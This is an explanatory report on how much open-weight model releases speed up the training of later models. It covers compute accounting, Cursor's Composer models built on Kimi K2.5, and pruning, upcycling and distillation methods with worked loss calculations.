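# Do open-weight AI releases speed up the training of later models, and by how much?

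## What counts as a release, and what counts as acceleration

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and many smaller developers have published models this way. Other developers have built on the weights, trained new models on text that the released models produced, used the released models to prepare training data, and copied their designs.

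These releases speed up the training of some later models. The help to followers, meaning developers behind the frontier that are trying to catch up, is well documented, but estimates of its size are rough. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a weak guess for one route: training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute (the processing work that training takes) several-fold. It is much less certain that releases speed up frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest existing capability. These developers have the most compute, and many of the most notable methods came from them.

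### How a language model is made

Developers first collect and clean text. In pretraining, they have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of that text and adjust its weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and many facts, but which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

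All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task repeatedly and a scorer rewards the good attempts. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that checks the answer.

Companies rarely publish how much compute each stage of development uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually full account for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the paper's figures in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), rounded, with shares calculated from them. The left-hand figures cover only the final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the right-hand figures cover both sizes and all variants,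 including experiments and failed runs.

| Stage | Final run, 32B reasoning model | Share | Whole Olmo 3 project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,000 | 86% | 4,074,000 | 49% |
| Further training on selected data and long texts | 53,000 | 4% | 2,481,000 | 30% |
| SFT | 18,000 | 1.5% | 300,000 | 4% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 700 | under 0.1% | 67,000 | 1% |
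| RL | 96,000 | 8% | 1,413,000 | 17% |
| Total | 1,217,000 | | 8,335,000 | |

Pretraining accounts for most of the GPU-hours in the final run but only about half of those in the whole project. This is because 82% of the project's GPU-hours went on development, which meant trying out data mixtures, settings and reward schemes before committing to a run. The table also leaves out about 4.9 million GPU-hours that the institute spent, on a different type of chip, on synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes, rewrites or labels.

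How much compute a release could save therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only the final run or the whole project. On the Olmo 3 figures, a developer that downloads a finished base model of this kind and skips pretraining needs about a seventh of the compute of the final run. It still needs about half of the compute of the whole project, assuming it can skip every pretraining experiment too. Skipping RL would save 8% of the final run's compute or 17% of the project's. These figures come from one family of fairly small models, and the split between stages may differ for others. Morrison and colleagues expect RL to take a growing share of compute as models produce longer chains of reasoning and use more tools.

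Experiments also account for a large share of compute at developers other than Olmo's. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns this from another developer could in principle skip much of the search, so we would expect followers to put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax's share is well above OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher. MiniMax's figure also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without them it drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound. With only three companies and such uncertain estimates, we can't tell whether followers generally spend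 a larger share on final runs.

A release can help with several parts of this process. Developers who start from released weights can skip pretraining. Distillation, which is training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, mostly supplies examples for SFT and can replace some RL. Released models can also write or filter data for any stage, and a published design reduces the number of experiments developers need to run.

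Saving on one stage of training can also change how much another stage helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study of how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL, found that RL helped little when the base model was weak. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL in a model of 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32%. A follower that starts from another developer's strong base model may therefore save the pretraining and also gain more from its own RL. The evidence for this is thin, because the model is tiny by current standards, and in the study's larger models extra RL sometimes failed to improve the score or slightly lowered it.

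### What a release contains

People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the term overstates what most developers release, because a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep the rest.

The weights are the expensive part, the product of all the compute described above. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it and train it further. They come with a description of the network's layout, since nobody could run them otherwise, and usually with code for running the model. The code for training it is a separate matter: Meta published the former for its Llama models and withheld the latter. Training data is scarcer still. Without data and training code an outsider cannot repeat the training, a limit that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concede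 even as they list savings in compute, capital and time among the benefits of open weights. (Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and has an interest in the matter.)

Many developers also publish a technical report that describes the model's design and training recipe. Developers can release a report without weights, or weights with little documentation, so the effects of the two need to be counted separately. If a later developer copies a method from a report, the released weights may not have helped it at all.

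Open-weight models also differ in their licences. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview from a software-industry analyst firm, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some way, under widely varying terms. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and a far larger version under one that restricts commercial use. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, attached tighter terms to its Kimi K3 than to K2. Many otherwise permissive licences forbid using the model to train other models, which is the use at issue here. It is doubtful how far such clauses bind anyone. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights at all, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

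A developer may announce a model and sell access to it before publishing the weights. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, when they released the weights at all. Anyone who dates an effect from the announcement may attribute to the weights something that happened before they were available.

The main alternative to publishing weights is an application programming interface, or API, through which customers send requests to the developer's servers and get text back, usually for a fee. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, but the altered weights stay on their machines. A customer can collect a closed model's answers and train a student model on them, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with its Claude models. But the customer cannot build a new model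 from the pretrained weights or inspect the network's layout.

Weights also give a distiller more information. Anyone running the model can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), while an API may return only the chosen token. An API provider can also watch for suspicious traffic, raise the price or close the account. A developer that has published weights can do none of this and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, cannot recall the copies. A follower that wants to train on a model's answers can already partly do so through an API, so a release mainly removes limits, but a follower that wants a base model to build on needs the weights.

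### Who speeds up, in what unit, and compared with what

"Speeding up AI" can mean speeding up any of three kinds of developer. The first is a product company that wants a model for a particular job, such as drafting legal documents, and has no plan to train one from scratch. A release may save it nearly the whole cost of developing a model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading one. But the company usually ends up with the released model plus some extra skill, so it can save an enormous amount without advancing what AI can do.

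A follower that pretrains its own models gains less from a release, because it still pays for pretraining and gets help only with data, post-training and design. This case matters most for how closely followers trail the leaders. A frontier developer already has a stronger model, so it has little to learn from a weaker one's answers. It can still adopt a design idea, or use a result that academics reached by working on open models. Epoch AI notes that developers with more compute also copy from those with less, and can do so more easily when those with less publish their models. The developer that releases a model can also gain from what outsiders do with it.

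The size of the help can be stated in three units. The most direct is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute needed to reach a given capability without the help ÷ compute needed with it

A multiplier of 2 means that help from an open-weight release halves the cost of training a later model. A developer can keep the money saved, finish sooner, or train a bigger model in the same time, so the multiplier alone doesn't measure how much earlier the model is finished.

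The second unit is the number of months by which the developer reaches the capability earlier. Converting a multiplier into months requires an assumption about growth. If a follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a multiplier *M* is equivalent to log *M* ÷ log *g* years of growth, so with fourfold growth a multiplier of 2 is equivalent to six months. The conversion holds only where compute limits the follower, and some delays don't shrink when less compute is needed. For example, Epoch AI observes that a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to spend, say, three months on a training run.

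One can instead fix the date and the budget and measure how much more capable the model is. Buyers and governments often want to know this, but the answer depends on the test, because a student model that has caught up in school mathematics may be well behind in everything else. The lag, meaning the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to reach it, also depends on the test. A 2024 Epoch AI report, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put it between 5 and 22 months depending on the task.

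All three units need a comparison with what would have happened if the developer had kept its weights private. Followers would usually have used another open model, a closed model's API, or their own experiments instead. Bengio and colleagues similarly use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The acceleration due to a release is what it adds beyond those alternatives, which can be small even if thousands of developers use the model.

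### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Open-weight models have multiplied since 2023 while AI capabilities have risen quickly, but this correlation doesn't show that the releases caused the progress. Spending on chips and data centres also soared in those years and would have produced rapid progress on its own. Progress also causes some releases. In 2024, OpenAI's closed model o1 showed that training a model to reason at length worked, and several developers followed within months, including DeepSeek with an open-weight model. DeepSeek's success then led other Chinese companies to publish weights, including Baidu, which cited it when giving up its commitment to closed models.

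The lag is no better as evidence, because it would have stayed roughly constant, as it has, whether releases helped nobody or helped leaders and followers in the same proportion. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the constant lag to the gap in compute between the two groups, which has not changed much.

Simply comparing developers that publish weights with those that do not is not enough to isolate the effect of publishing them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a 2025 study of how financial markets react to new models, notes that open models tend to be further from the frontier and that Chinese labs are more likely than American ones to release under open licences. Either fact might explain a difference between the two groups.

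A better design follows the same people before and after a release. *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a 2025 paper on the economics of open models, compared language-model researchers' contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub with those of a comparison group, before and after the release of LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model. The researchers' activity appeared to speed up over the following weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, less than three weeks after LLaMA, so the study also tried a 17-day window, in which the effect was smaller. Its author says that the data and method do not support strong causal claims. GitHub contributions are also a very indirect measure of how quickly later models are trained.

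The cleanest comparison comes from outside language models. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, a 2026 study of how records are broken, examined competitions in which entrants could see the leading solutions during one phase but not during another. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. Both phases belong to the same competitions, so differences between contests cannot explain the gap. This is fairly good evidence that seeing the best current solution speeds up improvement on it, but weaker evidence about AI developers. The figure counts records without measuring the size of each improvement, and a contestant can copy and adjust a visible solution far more easily than a developer can pretrain a model. Open weights also disclose less than a winning entry does, because they leave out most of the training recipe.

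## Starting a new model from released weights

A developer can build on released weights without knowing how the original developer trained them. It loads the weights into its own training program and continues training, whereas a developer training from scratch starts with random numbers. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, built its programming model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had published in early 2026. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 and two months later released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights.

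Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Users worked out that the model was built on Kimi's released weights, as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports, and Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the omission "a miss". Other companies may have built on released weights without telling anyone, so there are probably more cases than the known ones.

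### How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose its base model. The company compared K2.5 with two other Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested how much each model knew about programming, how well it kept track of a file through a long series of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. K2.5 scored 83.2% on knowledge, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, but DeepSeek V3.2 did better than K2.5 on the other two tests. The company chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored how well the models already worked as coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, because RL can change those skills drastically.

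K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks, called experts. Only 32 billion of K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters are active for any one token.

The next stage was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on text that the new developer chooses. Cursor chose mostly code. It used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long files and sessions. The stage ended with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. The model's error in predicting Cursor's private code fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the training.

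Cursor then ran RL in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that its customers' agents use. It scored attempts on whether the code worked and on qualities such as brevity. As the model improved, Cursor gave it more of the harder tasks. On long tasks, the model wrote summaries of its progress and continued from them. Cursor applied each attempt's final score to its summaries too, so the model learned to write useful ones.

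Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same weights as Composer 2 and expanded the later training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to restore it, and the program's existing tests score the result. Cursor also inserted hints at the points where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model to behave the same way without them.

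### What the extra training added

The table shows scores in percent for K2.5 and the two models that Cursor built on it. CursorBench tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In SWE-bench Multilingual, a model must fix reported problems in public software projects, and in Terminal-Bench, it must complete tasks by typing commands. The Composer 2.5 scores and Composer 2's score on the harder version of CursorBench come from Cursor's product page.

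| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder) | – | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

The size of the gain varies greatly by test. Composer 2 scored 25 points more than K2.5 on CursorBench, but that test uses Cursor's own tasks and tools, and only Composer 2 had been trained for them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one point above Moonshot's reported score for K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was 11 to 14 points, depending on which K2.5 score one uses. This is better evidence that the extra training made the model more capable outside Cursor's product.

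Cursor had never pretrained a large model of its own, but its Composer 2.5 scored within a few points of models from two frontier developers in an outside test of programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index of coding agents combines three benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's software. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's software and at a high reasoning setting. These scores measure the model together with its software, and they cover only programming.

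Cursor has not published test scores for the model between continued pretraining and RL, so outsiders cannot tell how many points each stage added. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* offers indirect evidence from a much smaller open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor took three copies of that model, gave them small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, and then trained each with the same RL. The copies that predicted Cursor's code better after pretraining earned higher rewards in RL. This fits the earlier finding that RL helps little when the base model is weak, but the evidence comes from only three versions of one small model.

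Cursor's earlier models offer another rough comparison. Cursor says it scaled up RL more than 20-fold between the first Composer and Composer 1.5, which raised the CursorBench score from 38.0 to 44.2. Composer 2 then added continued pretraining and reached 61.3. According to VentureBeat, Cursor credited the improvement to this first run of continued pretraining. But Cursor released the first Composer before K2.5 existed, so some of the improvement may have come from a better base model.

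Researchers also disagree about how far RL can improve a borrowed model. Some argue that RL mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions that it could already find. If so, the borrowed base would limit what the new developer could achieve with RL. Cursor measured both the model's average success and its chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts, and both rose. If RL only made the model more consistent, the second figure should have stayed flat, so the result suggests that the model learned to solve tasks that it couldn't solve before. But the evidence comes from Cursor's own tasks, and the model might have solved them before RL if it had been given many more attempts at each one.

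### How much compute the base saved

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own training at 85% of the compute, which leaves 15% for the base model.

These shares are enough to calculate a compute multiplier. Suppose that a finished model contains a total amount of compute *T*, and that the base accounts for a share *s* of it. The borrower pays for (1 − *s*)*T*. If it had to reproduce the base itself, at the same cost as the original developer's final run, it would pay for all of *T*. So:

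compute multiplier = *T* ÷ (1 − *s*)*T* = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Starting from released weights cut the compute that Cursor needed for Composer 2 by 25% (*s* = 0.25), which gives a multiplier of about 1.33. For Composer 2.5, it cut the compute by 15% (*s* = 0.15), which gives a multiplier of about 1.18.

The multiplier fell because Cursor did more training of its own. Both models inherited the same amount of compute from K2.5. Based on the stated shares, Cursor added three times that amount for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5. Much higher multipliers tend to belong to developers that change the released model only slightly. The multiplier would be about 7 for a developer that took Olmo 3's base model and repeated only the later stages of the final run.

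Both shares are Cursor's own claims, and neither Cursor nor Moonshot has published the totals needed to check them. Robinson gave his figure in response to criticism that Cursor had hidden its use of Kimi, so he had a reason to stress Cursor's own contribution. It is also unclear whether "the base" includes Moonshot's post-training of K2.5 or only its pretraining.

Even if the shares are right, they understate how much work Cursor avoided. Moonshot's final run came after experiments with data, settings and designs, and probably after failed runs, none of which Cursor had to repeat. In the Olmo 3 project, all pretraining work together took about 3.9 times the GPU-hours of the final pretraining run for the 32-billion-parameter model. If that ratio held for K2.5, Cursor would have avoided 3.9 times the compute of the base, and the multiplier for Composer 2 would rise from 1.33 to about 2.3.

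The figure of 2.3 is a high estimate, however, because it includes Moonshot's experiments but not Cursor's. Cursor must have run many experiments too, and in the Olmo 3 project, experiments and extra variants increased compute by a larger proportion in the later stages than in pretraining. So the release almost certainly saved Cursor more compute than K2.5's final run took, but the multiplier for the whole project could be above or below 1.33.

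The calculation also leaves out time. A developer without pretraining experience has to hire people, collect trillions of tokens of text and build a reliable training system before it can start pretraining, which itself takes weeks or months. Moonshot's paper on K2.5 dates from February 2026, and Composer 2 was available by 20 March. Cursor could not have pretrained a comparable model in that time, even with enough chips. The number of months the base model saved depends on how quickly Cursor could otherwise have obtained compute and staff.

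Other considerations make the help look smaller. Moonshot trained K2.5 to handle images as well as text, and a model specialised for coding might have managed with a cheaper base. The calculation also compares K2.5 with no base at all, but Cursor had already tested two other open-weight models that might have served nearly as well. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot could perhaps have sold Cursor similar access without publishing the weights, although Cursor might then never have tested the model.

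### Making a borrowed model smaller or larger

Cursor kept K2.5's size, but a developer can also change the size of a released model and keep much of what it has learned. Developers shrink a model by pruning it. They run the model on sample text, estimate how much each part contributes to the output, and delete the parts that contribute least. Pruning damages the model, so they repair it by distillation, with the original as the teacher.

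Nvidia researchers measured the saving in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). They cut one of the company's models from 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training it from scratch would have. The compute saving across all three models was only 1.8-fold, mainly because Nvidia still had to train the 15-billion-parameter model. A developer that starts from released weights skips that training, so it could save considerably more than 1.8-fold. It would save less than 40-fold, because the original model also has to process the text used to train the smaller one.

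Developers can enlarge a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, by turning it into a mixture of experts, a method called upcycling. They make several copies of some of the model's blocks, add a router to choose between them, and continue training. The copies start out identical and gradually specialise. The new model has many more parameters, but the compute for each token rises much less because the router sends each token to only a few of the copies.

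Google researchers tested this on language and image models in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). After extra training that used about half as much compute as training the original dense model, the upcycled models beat both the dense models and mixtures of experts trained from scratch with as much compute as the dense model. A developer that got the dense model for free would therefore have needed at most about half the compute to match those from-scratch models.

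Both results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were much smaller than K2.5, and neither study shows that the savings would be as large for a trillion-parameter model. Upcycling a dense model also matters less because strong open-weight models such as K2.5 are already mixtures of experts.

### What a borrower cannot easily change

A developer that starts from released weights also inherits the original developer's decisions, including the choice of tokenizer, the fixed list of words and word pieces into which the model divides text. The weights work only with that list. If the list is a poor fit for the borrower's languages or type of code, the model needs more tokens for the same text and costs more to run. The borrower can replace the tokenizer, but must then retrain at least the model's input and output layers, and may lose some of the knowledge it wanted to borrow.

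The network's design is also largely fixed. A borrower can add parts, as Cursor did when it trained extra layers that predict several tokens at once to make Composer 2 faster. But replacing the central parts would mean retraining much of the model. K2.5's design also caused Cursor some trouble during RL. One program generated the model's attempts and another updated its weights, and tiny numerical differences between the two could make them send the same token to different experts, which made the training less accurate. Cursor addressed this by recording which experts the first program had used and making the second use the same ones.

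Cursor could only build Composer 2 on a base model no larger than those other developers had published. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that Composer 2 is probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability. Larger base models have since been released, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has almost three trillion parameters, but they are harder to train further. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how Applied Compute, a company that offers fine-tuning of Kimi K3, had to redesign parts of its training system to handle the model efficiently. Publishing a very large model therefore helps developers that already have many chips and skilled engineers more than it helps small developers.

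A developer that starts from released weights inherits the gaps and errors in the original training data, and it usually cannot inspect that data to find them. More training can fill the gaps it knows about, as Cursor did with code.

### From a borrowed base to training from scratch

In April 2026, Cursor said that a shortage of compute had held its training back and announced a partnership with SpaceX, whose AI division (formerly xAI) was called SpaceXAI in mid-2026. SpaceX later bought Cursor. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it said that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI from scratch, rather than from released weights, using ten times as much total compute. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the model would use ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and be comparable in size to Anthropic's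 Opus and OpenAI's GPT models.

Cursor probably had little reason to start from released weights again. If the base made up 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, it would make up only 1.5% of a model with ten times the total compute, and 0.75% of one with twenty times. The multiplier would be below 1.02. To get that small saving, Cursor and SpaceXAI would have had to accept K2.5's size, tokenizer and design. A newer and larger release would save them more, but the same reasoning applies to any developer with a far larger compute budget than the best open-weight developer, which is a strong reason to expect released weights to save frontier developers little pretraining.

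On 8 July, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which appears to be the model they had planned. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the two companies trained it jointly, but does not say whether they started from scratch. Elon Musk called it "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That claim comes from the head of the company selling the model, and CursorBench cannot settle whether it is true because part of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data.

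If Grok 4.5 is the planned model, it contains none of K2.5's weights, but K2.5 may still have helped. Cursor had practised continued pretraining and large-scale RL on K2.5 before it worked on the larger model. Cursor also says it used its previous model to speed up work on Grok 4.5, including by having agents build RL environments. That model was Composer 2.5, so a descendant of K2.5 helped prepare the training of a model much larger than K2.5. Cursor doesn't say how much time or compute this saved.

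This makes it plausible that borrowing a base model can be a step towards training a frontier model, but it is weak evidence that Cursor needed to borrow one. SpaceXAI had already trained several generations of Grok models and owned the data centre. Cursor's main contribution to the data was trillions of tokens recording how people and agents write software, and it could have collected much of this from customers using other companies' models. A better test would be a company that started with borrowed weights and later pretrained a frontier model without buying, or being bought by, an experienced developer.

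## Teaching a new model with a released one

Developers can also use a released model as the teacher in distillation instead of building on its weights. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so developers can use distillation even when their model is too large or too unusual to start from a released base.

### Three forms of distillation

In text distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. This is SFT with a model as the author of the examples. For an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimises a quantity called cross-entropy:

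text loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ)

Here *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token at position *t*, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss falls as the student assigns the teacher's answer a higher probability.

Probability matching uses more information. At each position the teacher gives a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* in its vocabulary, and the student learns to give the same ones:

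matching loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) ÷ *q*(*v*)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they agree. Text distillation and probability matching both train the new model toward the teacher's probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of those probabilities. Probability matching needs less text to reach the same result.

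Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation that its training didn't cover, and the errors build up over a long answer. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score each token of it:

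on-policy loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) ÷ *p*(*v*)]

This is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and the student now writes the preceding text. Developers often look only at the token the student chose and use log *p* − log *q* as its reward in an ordinary RL program.

A vocabulary of three tokens shows the difference. Suppose that the text so far is "12 + 30 =", and that the two models give these probabilities for the next token:

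| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| forty | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In text distillation, the teacher will probably write "42". The loss is then −ln 0.50 = 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for "42". The example doesn't show that "forty" was also a reasonable way to begin.

Probability matching compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for all three tokens. The loss is 0.70 ln(0.70 ÷ 0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ 0.40) = 0.236 + 0.229 − 0.104 = 0.361. The two positive terms come from the good answers, to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does.

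The on-policy loss is 0.50 ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70) + 0.10 ln(0.10 ÷ 0.25) + 0.40 ln(0.40 ÷ 0.05) = −0.168 − 0.092 + 0.832 = 0.572. The wrong answer, "41", contributes the largest term because the student often gives it. The student receives a penalty of ln 8, or about 2.08, each time it writes "41", and a reward of 0.34 each time it writes "42". On-policy distillation therefore concentrates on the mistakes the student makes.

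### Which forms need the weights

Text distillation needs only the teacher's answers, so API access is enough. It can also happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

Probability matching needs the teacher's full set of probabilities, so it usually needs the weights. On-policy distillation repeatedly needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has just written during training. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a small mathematics model for Chinese schools, says this is possible only with access to the weights. However, a company could host a teacher and sell the probabilities, as Thinking Machines Lab does with open-weight models through its training service. The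 developer of a closed model could do the same, but it would be helping its competitors.

Developers who have a teacher model's weights still need hardware to run it. *Confucius3-Math* estimates that on-policy distillation from DeepSeek-R1 would take at least one extra server, with about eight high-end chips, just to run the teacher.

Differences between tokenizers are a further obstacle. The KL formulas compare the two models token by token, so both models must divide text in the same way. Suppose the teacher in the example has "42" and "41" as single tokens, but the student writes numbers one digit at a time. The student's first token would be "4", which isn't in the teacher's list. One can work out the right targets by hand here. The student should give "4" a probability of 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 and then, after "4", give "2" a probability of 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93. But real vocabularies have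 over a hundred thousand tokens, and the token boundaries fall in different places throughout a long answer, so developers have to settle for approximations.

Text distillation avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can re-split the teacher's text. DeepSeek could therefore use R1 to teach models from Alibaba and Meta. Releasing the weights makes the two richer forms of distillation possible, but they work best for students that share the teacher's tokenizer. Such students are mostly models from the same family, including those that outsiders build on its released base models.

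### What DeepSeek-R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, together with several smaller student models that it had trained on R1's answers. Developing the teacher's skill had taken a great deal of RL. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran RL directly on a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. Training took about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512) and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself started from the same base model and went through two rounds each of SFT and RL.

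The students needed much less. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained the Qwen students on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, using SFT and no RL. The table compares three of them with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned models of the same size and generation. Besides AIME, it covers MATH-500 (competition-style problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Scores are in percent. The teacher's scores come from DeepSeek, and the rest come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

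| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Alibaba's version | 0.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B taught by R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Alibaba's version | 15.2 | 83.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 14B taught by R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's version | 18.8 | 84.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 32B taught by R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

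A student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter student closed 88% of the gap between Alibaba's model and R1 on AIME, but only 57% on GPQA. The 1.5-billion-parameter student closed 35% and 10%. The students probably closed more of the gap on AIME because it mostly rewards long, careful working, which they can pick up from examples, while GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Small models have less room to store that knowledge, and 800,000 worked answers don't contain much of it.

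DeepSeek also trained smaller models directly with RL and reported that the distilled students did better. This makes sense, because RL can only reward a good solution after the model has found one, and a small model rarely solves hard problems by itself. Distillation gives it the teacher's solutions to learn from. The comparison depends on how much effort DeepSeek put into the RL runs, and it does not show that RL on a small model could never catch up.

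The student models showed other developers that a model could learn from R1's outputs. Once R1 was released, anyone could use it to produce more training examples like the ones the students learned from, on any subject, without repeating the millions of attempts used to train R1.

### What distillation costs compared with RL

Alibaba ran the cleanest cost comparison for the Qwen3 models, which it released a few months after R1. Alibaba took a student with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's text. It then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming tasks:

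| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distillation only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not published |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than RL and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. RL gives one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, while the teacher gives the student a signal for each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds that distillation raised the student's chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. As with Composer 2, this suggests that the student became able to solve more problems, as well as solving them more consistently.

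The GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They therefore understate the compute that distillation required for Alibaba, which had to train the teacher itself, but the exclusion is correct for a developer using someone else's released model.

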